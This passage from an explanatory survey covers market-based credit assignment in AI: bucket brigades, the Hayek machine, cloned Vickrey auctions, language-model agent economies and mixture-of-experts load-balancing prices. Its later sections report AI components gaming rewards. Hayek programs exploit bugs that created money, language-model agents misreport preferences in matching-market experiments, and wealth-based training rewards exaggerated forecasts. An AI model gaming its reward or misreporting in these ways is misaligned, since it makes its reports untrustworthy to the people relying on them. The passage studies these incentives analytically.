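| Finder | 4 to the house | 6 from the reader | 2 |
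| Reader | 6 to the finder | 8 from the writer | 2 |
| Writer | 8 to the reader | 10 as the reward | 2 |

All three profit, although only the writer received the reward. In general, the component that acts at step $t$ earns

$$r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t$$

where $r_t$ is any reward at that step, $b_t$ is its own bid and $b_{t+1}$ is the next winner's bid. Adding up the profits cancels every bid except the first, so the components together earn the reward of 10 minus the 4 that went to the house.

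The same payments penalize a harmful component. If a careless reader wins with a bid of 7 and extracts the wrong figures, a writer that recognizes the error may bid only 3 for the result, and the careless reader loses 4. If the writer misses the error and bids 8, the careless reader earns 1 and the writer loses 8 when the answer fails. The careless reader then starts to lose money only after the writer has lowered its bid or gone bankrupt. Blame and credit therefore move back through the chain one step at a time, over several attempts.

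A component's ideal bid is the total reward expected if it acts now and the best components act afterward, which reinforcement learning researchers call the *Q-value*. If every component bid its Q-value, the highest bidder would always be the right one to act, but getting components to bid that way is difficult.

### From Holland's rules to the Hayek machine

John Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s applied the bucket brigade to if-then rules, which could bid whenever their conditions matched the situation. Many rules were active at once, and they usually shared the reward. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue that this created bad incentives, because a rule could earn money by being active when payment was made, even if its action made the result worse. Classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few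 rules.

In Chang and colleagues' account, the next step came in 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber required the payments to balance, so that no transaction created or destroyed credit. His neural bucket brigade of 1989 applied the idea to a neural network, using changes in connection weights as the payoffs. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) then proposed the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which components could also enter the market and go bankrupt. A newcomer could establish itself only if its expected profit was higher than that of its direct competitors.

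In the version of 2000, each component is a small program with a balance of money, and the system runs as follows:

1. Each program simulates its own actions on the current situation and estimates the value of the result. It bids this estimate or its whole balance, whichever is lower.
2. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid.
3. A program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the copy's starting capital and later receives a share of the copy's profit, usually a tenth.
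4. Every program pays a tiny tax on each instruction it executes. The system removes any program whose balance falls below its starting capital and returns what is left to its creator.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a block-stacking problem in which it had to copy a target stack of colored blocks, using only three other stacks as working space. It received a reward only after declaring the copy finished. The first programs were random code. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block targets, using hundreds of programs in sequence. Three types of program had evolved: "cleaners" that removed wrong blocks, "stackers" that added right ones, and "closers" that declared the job done. Most programs bid roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks they would leave, so the stacker that would make the most progress usually won.

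That run used a built-in function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the machine solved problems of about 50 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic also tested a neural network trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value of each situation toward the estimate for the next one. The network reached four blocks without the function and eight with it. Because they ran these comparisons themselves, they may have tuned the network imperfectly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

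The machine also learned to solve some puzzles from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a small grid to free one of them. For one puzzle with a reward of 13, Baum and Durdanovic published the winning bids:

| Auction | Winning program | Bid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1052 | 6.75 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A1011 | 7.37 | 1.84 |
| 3 | A1006 | 9.21 | 4.53 |
| 4 and 5 | A1198 | 13.74, then 13.85 | −0.74 |

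The bids rose as the puzzle came closer to a solution. The last program won twice in a row, so it paid its second bid to itself. It slightly overestimated the reward and lost money here, but it made a profit on other puzzles.

If the only reward comes at the end, bids have to rise in this way, because a component profits only when the next bid is higher than its own. A human programmer would naturally give an urgent early rule a high bid, and that rule would soon go broke. The simple rules in Baum's first machine had this problem, and the machine solved large block problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress.

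### Property rights and conservation of money

Baum and Durdanovic attribute the machine's success to its economic rules. Everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another receives. Each auction sells the whole situation to one program, and only that program can then act on it, sell it or collect its reward. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself.

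If these rules hold and every program accepts only profitable trades, a newcomer can profit only by increasing the total reward, because any program that would lose from a trade would refuse it. Real programs start out far from rational, but those that make bad trades go bankrupt.

Baum and Durdanovic then broke the rules on purpose:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A higher tax, so that money leaked out | The population collapsed to essentially random programs |
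| Starting capital for newcomers from outside the system | Programs exploited the new money and stopped cooperating on problems |
| A winner drawn at random, with chances proportional to the bids | The machine never solved more than six blocks |

The third change violates property rights because a low bidder can sometimes take a valuable situation from its owner. If a good program bids 9 and a useless one bids 1, the useless one wins a tenth of the time, and the previous program receives 1 for work worth 9. But random selection also causes more mistakes. With a 90% chance of picking the right program at each step, a chain of 100 steps would run without error about once in 38,000 attempts. The experiment shows that long chains need reliable selection, but it can't isolate the effect of property rights on incentives.

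The result for outside money supports the economic argument more clearly. Bugs in the code also created money more than once, and each time the programs learned to exploit the bug.

### Second-price auctions and cloned components

Competition in the Hayek machine pushes bids toward the right values, but nobody had proved that such a system would end up with the best overall behavior. One obstacle is that winners pay what they bid. If a turn is worth 10 to the writer and the next-highest bid is 6, a writer free to choose its bid gains more by bidding 6.01 than 10. The reader receives that payment, so it gets too little credit.

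In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If a turn is worth 10 to the writer component and the runner-up bids 6, the writer wins with any bid above 6 and pays 6. Bidding its true value is best whatever the other components bid, because a lower bid could only lose it a profitable turn and a higher bid could only win it an unprofitable one.

Chang and colleagues extend this to many steps. In their system, a turn is worth its immediate reward plus the next step's highest bid, which may be discounted slightly because it comes later. This creates money, because the reader receives the writer's bid of 10 while the writer pays only 6. The writer's bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it could even bid 100, and the reader would then value its turn at 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

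The solution is to include at least two copies of every component. A turn is worth the same to two identical writers, so both bid 10 if they bid truthfully. The winner then pays 10, the full value of the turn, and the reader receives the same amount.

By the main theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium in this *cloned Vickrey society* for every component to bid its Q-values honestly, meaning that no component can gain by changing only its own bids. For a task with a fixed last step, the proof works backward. The last auction is an ordinary second-price auction for a known reward, so honest bidding is best. That determines what a turn is worth one step earlier, where honest bidding is again best, and the argument repeats back to the first step. In such tasks, honest bidding is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly eliminating bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes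 do worse.

At this equilibrium, nobody makes a profit. In the example with the finder, reader and writer, all the winning bids would be 10 if later rewards count in full, and the house would collect the entire reward. A component's bid then measures the value of its action, while its accumulated wealth is uninformative. Chang and colleagues' components have no budgets. Each pair of copies shares a neural network that sets their bids and is trained on the profit from each auction. Immediate profit is enough for training because the next bid already reflects later rewards.

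The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the equilibrium with truthful bids, and in other equilibria the wrong component can win. Suppose a turn is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays the second's bid, 0. The second would have to pay 100 to take over, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Shared networks rule out this equilibrium, because the first component's copy would also bid 100, and the winner would pay 100 for a turn worth 1.

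### Experiments with cloned components

The bidding networks choose their bids partly at random, so two copies rarely bid exactly the same amount. The payment rule therefore still matters, and Chang and colleagues compared three versions:

| Version | The winner pays | The previous winner receives | Weakness without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Components bid too little |
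| Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | Creates money |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Gives too little credit to earlier steps |

The simplest test had one step and four actions, worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cloned components in a second-price auction bid closest to these values and chose the best action most reliably. Without clones, bids in the second-price auction were less accurate, because a component that wins easily gains nothing by learning the exact value of its action.

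In a second test, the system moved left or right along a row of six positions and earned a reward of 0.8 only by reaching the right end. Without copies, bids under the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving version fell almost to zero, and no version learned the best behavior. In the plain Vickrey version, "left" sometimes outbid "right", even with copies. The credit-conserving version with copies learned fastest.

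A third test shows how too little credit can change the system's behavior. One component earns 0.5 by moving from position X to Y, and another earns 0.5 by moving back. A rival can stay at X and earn 0.3 per step, so alternating is better. The only other option at Y leads to a permanent penalty, and the component offering it bids 0. Because this is the second-highest bid at Y, the credit-conserving rule gives the component that moved there nothing from the next auction, so its turn at X is worth only 0.5. If the rival stays at X, it receives the second-highest bid from the next auction there, which is 0.5. If later rewards count in full, its turn is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so it wins every time and the system stays at X. Copying the components at Y raises the second-highest bid there and solves the problem.

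Chang and colleagues also tried two larger tasks. In one, the components were trained routines for opening a door and walking to a colored goal. When the rewarded goal changed, the auction system adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same routines. In the other, components rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits until a fixed classifier could read them, and the system averaged 0.933 out of 1. Both tasks are still small, with three to five training runs each, so the results show that the method can work but not that it can compete with standard reinforcement learning on hard tasks.

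### The rules of Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* returns to Baum's design and replaces the small programs with language-model agents, which differ only in their prompts, bids and balances. One prompt asks whether the agent should wake up in the current situation, and the other tells it what to do. Training works as follows:

1. The agents that wake up enter an auction with bucket-brigade payments.
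2. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the reward.
3. If an agent goes bankrupt, the program removes it, restores the other agents' earlier balances and repeats the task, up to a set number of times.
4. All agents pay rent at regular intervals, so an agent that never wins also goes bankrupt eventually.
5. New agents join. Some have mutated versions of the richest agent's prompts, which *Economy of Minds* calls exploitation. Others have corrected versions of a bankrupt or poor agent's prompts, which it calls exploration.

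During testing, nobody pays or earns anything, and the auction only decides who acts.

An agent cannot change its bid. When a newcomer first enters the bidding, the program sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it is certain to win once. Suppose the highest competing bid is 4 and the newcomer's is set at 4.1. If its turns bring in more than 4.1 on average, it will probably survive. The next newcomer bids 4.2, and the bids keep rising until they reach what a turn is worth. After that, newcomers pay too much and go bankrupt.

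This process can replace a good agent with a worse one. If the old agent's turns are worth 5 and the newcomer's are worth 4.5, the newcomer still wins every auction they both enter and makes a profit. The old agent earns nothing in those situations, keeps paying rent and may disappear. *Economy of Minds* proves that, in the long run, the highest surviving bid comes close to the value of the best possible agent. But the theorem assumes that nearly optimal newcomers keep arriving and that average payoffs stay constant, whereas payoffs in a changing population depend on the other agents' bids. The theorem also describes an endless process, while the finance experiment had only 30 training tasks.

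Fixed bids are also cruder than the Hayek machine's bids, which depended on the situation, because an agent here can only wake up or stay asleep. If an agent that bids 5 alternates with a checker that bids 6, the agent gains 1 on each exchange and the checker loses 1, however useful the checks are. The checker can recover its losses only from the final reward or from a higher bidder that acts after it.

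The system also departs from Baum and Durdanovic's conservation rule. New agents can start with money, and the published procedure doesn't take it from the parent's balance. Breaking the rule may be less dangerous here because the agents don't choose their own bids and the population has a maximum size. Bankruptcy should eventually remove any single agent that always overbids. But a group of agents can survive if its members cover one another's losses, because payments within the group cancel out.

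### Results on five tasks

*Economy of Minds* mostly compares groups of limited agents with "complete" agents that can attempt the whole task alone. On MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, each limited agent could write at most 256 tokens at a time. On financial research, each had access to only one of the tools.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a complete agent |
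| Financial research | 60.0% after training | 45.0% for a complete agent, 50.0% for a debate among limited agents |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average and 5.0% at best for self-improving complete agents |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a complete agent, 80.2 for a specialized search method |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

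The much-quoted MATH score of 57.0% comes from the best run, and the average is eight points below the complete agent. The population started at 15.9%, so training clearly improved it. The model's officially reported score is 51.9%, but that is without the training on 100 problems that the population received. With Gemma-2-9B, the population reached 45.1%, compared with an official score of 44.3%.

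The finance test has only 20 questions, so the scores of 60.0% and 45.0% represent 12 and nine correct answers, and each has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Self-improving complete agents, a fairer comparison because they also learned from experience, scored 50.0%. The science test also has 20 questions, and the best scores being compared are four correct answers and one.

The chip-design task was to find an efficient way to run each of 24 neural-network operations on a given chip. A single complete agent achieved about 90% of the improvement over the specialized search method, and the market added the rest. The agents repeatedly found a known efficient pattern without being given it, but for at least one operation their best design was worse than the specialized method's.

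The strongest result is on a task where the agents repeatedly edited a program for sending data between cloud providers. The starting program had a cost of 1,035, and repeated attempts by multiple agents without evolution reduced it only to 999. The economy used 30 episodes and the evolutionary coding agent used 300 iterations, but these units are not comparable. The ten episodes with published details averaged about 11 agent actions each, and all the living agents also had to decide at every step whether to wake up.

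The agents' prompts and the order in which the agents acted both changed during training. In the science experiment, an early success took ten steps, including repeated checks by a separate verifier. The reasoning agent gradually acquired instructions to check its own work, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A later problem took only three steps, although verifiers were still available. But the designers set some ordering rules, such as blocking the same role from acting twice in a row and allowing only certain agents to finish the task.

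### How much comes from the auction?

*Economy of Minds* removed parts of the system one at a time on the finance task:

| Version | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowers the average score by 4.5 points, less than one question is worth on the test, while removing exploration lowers it by 26.5 points. On this evidence, evolutionary search over prompts matters far more than the auction, and a system without auctions still scores slightly above a complete agent.

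However, the version without exploration scores far below the 45.0% that the population scored before any training. Bankruptcy may have removed agents with necessary tools while nothing suitable replaced them. If so, the 26.5 points partly measure the harm from those losses. Measured from the starting score, the full system gains 7.5 points and the version without auctions gains 3.0, so the auction would account for more than half of a small improvement. A test with 20 questions is too small to settle which reading is right.

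The two mechanisms also overlap, because the auction's payments decide which agents are rich enough to copy and which go bankrupt. A cleaner experiment would keep the same rules for creating agents, but let a simple model choose which agent acts and give equal credit to every agent that took part in a success. If the full system still did better, the payments would be responsible. Chang and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the auction, since they involve no evolution and the components learn only through their bids, but they use much simpler tasks.

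Moderate changes to the economy lowered the average score on MATH by less than five percentage points. Multiplying rent by ten lowered it from 43.9% to 41.8%, multiplying rewards by four lowered it to 40.9%, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%. The best run's score fell further, from 57.0% to between 44.0% and 47.0%. Reversing the order of the training problems, so that the hardest came first, lowered the score at the end of training from about 57% to about 47%.

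None of these experiments shows that a market is the best use of a given amount of computation. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations so far have had only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers plan to compare a larger population against a stronger model and against a single model given more computation per problem, all on equal budgets.

### Adding a generalist

An agent that could do everything might win every auction and make the others useless. To test this, *Economy of Minds* added an agent with all four tools to the finance population. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, but soon only one generalist remained. Two groups of specialists, one searching company filings and the other searching the web, grew to between five and eight agents each.

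*Economy of Minds* attributes this to how the prompts evolved. The filing specialists' prompts gained precise instructions for avoiding their own recurring mistakes, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt gained broad advice to check sources, periods and definitions, which gave it no particular advantage at any step.

The bidding rule could also explain why the generalist didn't take over. Each new specialist enters with a higher bid than its competitors, so a generalist with a fixed bid loses its turn to any newcomer that becomes active in the same situation, even if the generalist would do the job better. The experiment also counts agents but doesn't measure whether adding the generalist improved the answers. It shows that having access to every tool didn't give the generalist a monopoly under these rules, but it doesn't show that specialists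 were the better choice.

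## Do prices already operate inside large neural networks?

In many large language models, a trained router, rather than an auction, chooses among specialized components at every step. The method that balances the load across those components computes prices in the economist's sense, but these prices have a much narrower role than prices in a full market.

### Routing tokens to experts

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a *mixture-of-experts* layer, many parallel subnetworks take the place of one large one. Engineers call these subnetworks "experts", but they are trained components and not the sources of advice that online learning compares. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe what happens to each token:

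1. The router gives every expert a score, usually by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.
2. The $K$ experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, weighted by their scores.

The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts at a time.

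Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on gets more training, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. The rest stay undertrained, and the chips that hold them sit idle. The older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that a strong penalty can hurt performance on the main task when it works against specialization.

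### Balancing as an assignment problem

Suppose a batch has $T$ tokens and the layer has $E$ experts, so that a perfectly even load is $L=KT/E$ tokens per expert. Let $\gamma_{ik}$ be the score of expert $k$ for token $i$, and let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise. The best balanced assignment solves

$$\max_x \sum_{i,k}\gamma_{ik}x_{ik}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k x_{ik}=K \text{ for each token},\quad \sum_i x_{ik}=L\text{ for each expert}$$

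Every constraint in such a problem has a *dual variable*, which measures how much the best total would change if the constraint were slightly looser. The dual variable for an expert's capacity is the price of a place at that expert. At the right prices, each token can choose the $K$ experts with the highest score minus price, and apart from ties, these separate choices together produce the best balanced assignment.

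Solving the whole problem for every layer and every batch takes too long. One method from 2021 ran an actual auction in each layer and stopped it early, but even that adds work to every step. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adjusts the prices only once per batch. It gives each expert a *bias*, which is the price with its sign reversed, and adds it to the expert's score before the selection. In general form, the update is

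$$b_k \leftarrow b_k-\varepsilon\,(A_k-L)$$

where $A_k$ is the expert's load in the last batch and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. An overloaded expert's bias falls and an underloaded one's rises. DeepSeek's own version moves each bias by a fixed 0.001, whatever the size of the error. The bias affects only which experts run, and the original scores still set the weights of their outputs. DeepSeek used the method to train its V3 and V4 models.

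In this example, four tokens each go to one of two experts, so the target load is two tokens per expert. The tokens' scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.55 for expert 1, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.38 and 0.45 for expert 2. The step size is 0.05, and every batch contains the same four tokens.

| Batch | Bias of expert 1 | Bias of expert 2 | Loads | Total of winning scores plus biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 and 0 | 2.87 |
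| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 3 and 1 | 2.57 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 2 and 2 | 2.53 |

The two tokens with the weakest preference for expert 1 move to expert 2, and the biases then stop changing. The final total of 2.53 equals the highest total score of any balanced assignment. The earlier totals are upper bounds on that score, and each update is a gradient step that lowers the bound.

### What the theory guarantees

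Han and Zhong first analyze DeepSeek's fixed step for scores that never change. They prove that tokens move only toward less loaded experts, and that every load eventually stays within $E-1$ tokens of the target. With 64 experts and a target of 24,576 tokens, as in their experiments, the deviation would be at most 0.3%. But the proof requires a step so small that no two tokens make the same switch at once. With 262,144 tokens in a batch, the step would have to be at least 260 times smaller than the usual 0.001.

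The second analysis treats balancing as online learning. In each round the algorithm chooses the biases, new scores arrive at random, and the loss is the upper bound from the table's last column. Regret compares the algorithm with the best fixed set of biases. If the step size in round $n$ is a suitable constant divided by $n$, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises the bound by 45%, whereas a square-root bound would rise tenfold. The proof assumes that scores are independent and that each expert's distribution stays the same, which can hold only approximately while the network is training. Low regret here means that the prices are well chosen, but it doesn't imply that the network's predictions are accurate.

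To compare step sizes, Han and Zhong trained 216 models with a billion parameters each and kept the setting with the lowest prediction loss for each method:

| Method | Prediction loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the training loss | 3.690 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek's fixed step | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking as $1/n$ | 3.682 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking as $1/\sqrt n$ | 3.646 | 0.090 |

The penalty balanced the load best but gave the worst predictions. The $1/n$ step, which has the regret guarantee, gave worse predictions than DeepSeek's fixed step and balanced the load about equally well.

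### Setting the price in one step

A fixed step is hard to tune because a small one adapts slowly and a large one makes the loads oscillate, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains. Jianlin Su's *MoE World Tour* (2026) starts from the assignment problem instead and derives *quantile balancing*, which calculates each bias directly. For every token, the method finds the smallest bias that would get a given expert selected. It then sorts these biases and picks the one that gives the expert its target share of tokens. In the example with two experts, any price difference between 0.24 and 0.60 balances the load, and quantile balancing sets it to 0.60 in one step, where the two experts tie for the second token. Kimi K3 uses a version of this method.

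In large training runs, each group of chips sees only part of the batch. Some implementations average the figures that the groups compute separately, which generally doesn't give the correct figure for the whole batch. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) compute the exact figure by having the groups exchange two rounds of counts, about half a megabyte per layer. They tested this on a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. After 100 billion tokens, the busiest expert in the worst layer was 74% above its target load, compared with 92% when the groups' figures were averaged. Predictions also improved on all six benchmarks, though each result comes from a single training run.

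Exact balancing calculates its biases exactly for one batch but applies them to the next, so the resulting balance is not exact. One price per expert also cannot balance every small group of tokens that the chips process together. Within those groups, the busiest expert still received more than six times its target load. Neitemeier and colleagues reduced this imbalance with a second correction that acts on the router's training gradients. After 100 billion tokens, the correction improved the balance both within groups and overall, but predictions were slightly worse than with exact balancing alone. After 500 billion tokens, average accuracy was 48.6% with the correction and 48.3% without it.

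### Explicit congestion prices

*PMR* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the price into the router's formula. The router compares each token with a set of learned reference patterns, and a table of scores links each pattern to the experts. The router subtracts an expert's "congestion price" from each of that expert's scores. The price rises when the expert's share of the tokens exceeds a tolerance band and falls when the share drops below it. Unlike DeepSeek's bias, this price also affects the weights of the selected experts' outputs.

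Across three small models, the new router and prices together raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points. Most of that gain may come from the router rather than the prices. In the one model where Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, the new router with an ordinary penalty raised accuracy by 0.95 points, and replacing the penalty with prices added 0.59. That replacement raised accuracy on four benchmarks and lowered it on three. When they set the prices to zero in two trained models, the load became less even in every layer, so the prices did affect the balance.

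*Congestion or Temperature?* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested whether the router in OLMoE, an open language model, behaves as if it charged a price for congestion, though nobody programmed one, and found little evidence that it does. The paper fitted the experts' loads at 14 training checkpoints with a model that favors good experts but subtracts a penalty that grows with an expert's load. The best estimate of the penalty was zero in 223 of 224 combinations of layer and checkpoint, and a simpler model without the penalty, which only adjusts how sharply the softmax favors high scores, fitted the loads just as well. This doesn't prove that congestion has no influence, because a penalty and a flatter softmax look almost the same when loads are nearly even. An earlier version of the paper reported that the penalty rose and then fell during training. Mouzouni withdrew that result because the estimate changed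 when a constant was added to every score, which has no effect on routing.

### What these prices leave out

A load-balancing price depends only on how many tokens an expert receives. Suppose expert 2 in the example makes every prediction worse. Training may lower the router's scores for it, but its load then falls below the target, so its bias rises until it gets half the tokens again. In the Hayek machine, by contrast, a program went bankrupt if nobody would pay for its actions.

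The experts also hold no wealth and choose no bids. The router sets their scores, and nobody receives the prices charged to tokens. Instead of rewarding accuracy through payments, gradient training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce the prediction loss. Equal loads are an engineering target. If one expert were the best choice for most tokens, a market could add similar experts, whereas load balancing sends some of those tokens to other experts.

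### A network as a series of auctions

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make a broader claim, that ordinary neural networks are a special case of markets. Their theorem covers fully connected networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and replaces negative results with zero. They construct the market as follows:

1. The current situation is the list of numbers that the last layer produced.
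2. Each agent stands for one fixed choice of weights and constants for one layer. If it wins the auction, it applies them to the list.
3. Agents whose weights match those of the given network start with money, and all others start with none. Since no agent can bid more than it owns, the matching agent wins at each layer.
4. After the last layer, the reward is the negative of the prediction loss.

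Running the auctions in order performs the same calculation as the network. But the construction takes the weights as given, so it works equally well for a trained network and a random one. Each auction has only one bidder with money, so competition selects nothing. The reward is never positive, so if the agents kept trading, their total wealth could only shrink unless the designer added a constant to the reward.

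### Wide markets and the chain rule

In the auctions described so far, the winner buys the whole situation and must value all of it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a *wide market*, which divides the situation into several goods. Each agent buys a bundle, transforms only what it owns, and sells the result. In a system that answers questions about company accounts, a component that extracts figures could buy a single filing without valuing anything else, while other components work on other filings.

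Prices are harder to find in such a market because the value of one good can depend on which others an agent holds. Computing prices that balance supply and demand is often intractable, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a method for doing so. They also leave open how to divide a situation among agents that each observe only part of it.

If an agent knows the prices $p_k$ of its outputs $y_k$, it can work out what one more unit of input $x_j$ is worth:

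$$\text{price offered for } x_j=\sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j}\,p_k$$

For example, if another kilogram of wheat yields 0.8 kilograms of flour at $2 per kilogram and 0.2 kilograms of bran at $0.50 per kilogram, a mill can offer up to $1.70 for it. *Backpropagation*, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, applies the same chain rule from the last layer back to the first. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, an essay by John Wentworth, drew this connection earlier for a single chain of producers, and the wide market extends it to many goods.

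In a two-layer network with $h=w_1x$ and $y=w_2h$, where $x=1$, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 7 and the reward is $-(y-7)^2$, the reward rises at a rate of 2 per unit of $y$, so the price of $y$ is 2. The price of $h$ is then 3 × 2 = 6, and the price of $x$ is 2 × 6 = 12. The first layer buys $x$ at 12 and sells $h$ at 6, so its profit is $6w_1x-12x$. Raising $w_1$ increases this profit at a rate of 6, which is the gradient that backpropagation gives for $w_1$. A later essay by Pallavi Sudhir, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, states that in a chain of any length, if every layer adjusts its weights to raise its own profit at the current prices, the result is ordinary gradient training.

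### Why gradient training is not market selection

This equivalence holds only for small steps at fixed prices. If the price stayed at 6, the first layer could increase its profit without limit by raising $w_1$. But the output reaches the correct answer at $w_1=2.33$, where the price of $h$ drops to zero. Gradient training works because each layer changes its weights only slightly before the algorithm recalculates every price.

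In this account, no layer has a competitor, a budget or a risk of bankruptcy. Pallavi Sudhir acknowledges that the essay leaves out wealth. The auction theorem includes wealth, but it copies a finished network and doesn't show how a market would find the weights. Neither result implies that moving money between agents would find the same solutions as gradient training.

The search would also be enormous. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about a million weights, and allowing just ten values for each would require more than $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ agents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that listing agents blindly is less efficient than following gradients. They suggest hybrids in which gradients train the weights and a market operates only when changing the network's structure seems worthwhile. Such a market could let the number of processing steps vary with the difficulty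 of the input, but they report no experiments on this.

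## When does a component gain by misreporting?

A component has an incentive to misreport only if something adjusts its reports according to what they earn. Frozen betting functions don't meet this condition, and neither does a forecasting model trained with gradients only to reduce its prediction error. Such a model can hold simulated wealth, but that wealth doesn't affect its training.

Training a component on its own payoff may give it incentives that nobody planned. The Hayek machine's programs, for example, learned to exploit bugs that created money. An independent service has incentives from the start, because its owner can tune its reports to win money or a larger share of future queries. Saying that a component "wants" weight or wealth means only that training, selection or an owner shapes its reports to gain more of either.

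A language model with frozen parameters may still work out a profitable misreport while it runs if its prompt describes the market's rules and gives it a goal.

### Misreporting by language-model agents

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in simulated matching markets with two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents, acting for job seekers, students or parents, each received a true ranking of five employers, schools or nurseries. Each then submitted a ranking that could differ from the true one, and a fixed rule determined the matches. Every agent knew the rule and everyone's preferences.

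Under the Boston rule, which that city's public schools traditionally used, every acceptance is final. An applicant who ranks a popular school first and gets rejected may find that the second choice has already filled up, so it can pay to rank a safer school first. The agents misreported far more often under this rule than under any other, and those who did so often got a better match than honesty would have brought them. Under three other rules they were mostly honest, and more so than people in earlier experiments:

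| Rule | Can a misreport pay? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance (acceptances stay provisional until the end) | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (a variant that gives applicants better matches) | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Serial dictatorship (applicants choose in random order) | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often left agents worse off. Under a fifth rule, top trading cycles, honesty is always the best strategy, yet the Gemini agents were honest only about 70% to 90% of the time. The GPT agents misreported more when the prompt described the same problem as a job market. Some agents named the rules and the best strategies for them in their reasoning, although the prompts contained neither, so they probably knew them from their training text.

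These agents ranked options once and didn't forecast probabilities or learn from repeated payments, so the experiment can't show how often forecasting components would misreport. It does show that a frozen language model can still misreport.

### Expected wealth rewards exaggeration

The wealth rule for Kelly bettors multiplies a component's wealth by $p/m$ if it rains and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it stays dry, where $p$ is the component's report and $m$ is the market price. Suppose the price is 0.5, and a component too small to move it believes the chance of rain is 0.6.

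| Report | Wealth multiplied by, if rain | Wealth multiplied by, if dry | Expected multiple | Expected change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.12 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.20 | −∞ |

The expected multiple is linear in $p$, so its highest value is at one end of the range. A component that maximizes its expected wealth therefore reports 1 when its belief is above the price and 0 when it is below. Under this rule, a component has an incentive to report its true belief only if it maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, because its payoff is then a logarithmic score.

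If the component faces ten such rounds and reports 1 every time, it multiplies its expected wealth by 6.2, compared with 1.5 for honest reports. But it has a 99.4% chance of going bankrupt, and all of its expected wealth comes from the 0.6% chance that its wealth grows 1,024-fold. Training components to maximize average final wealth therefore teaches them to exaggerate. Training them on the logarithm of wealth avoids this.

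### Experts that want a high weight

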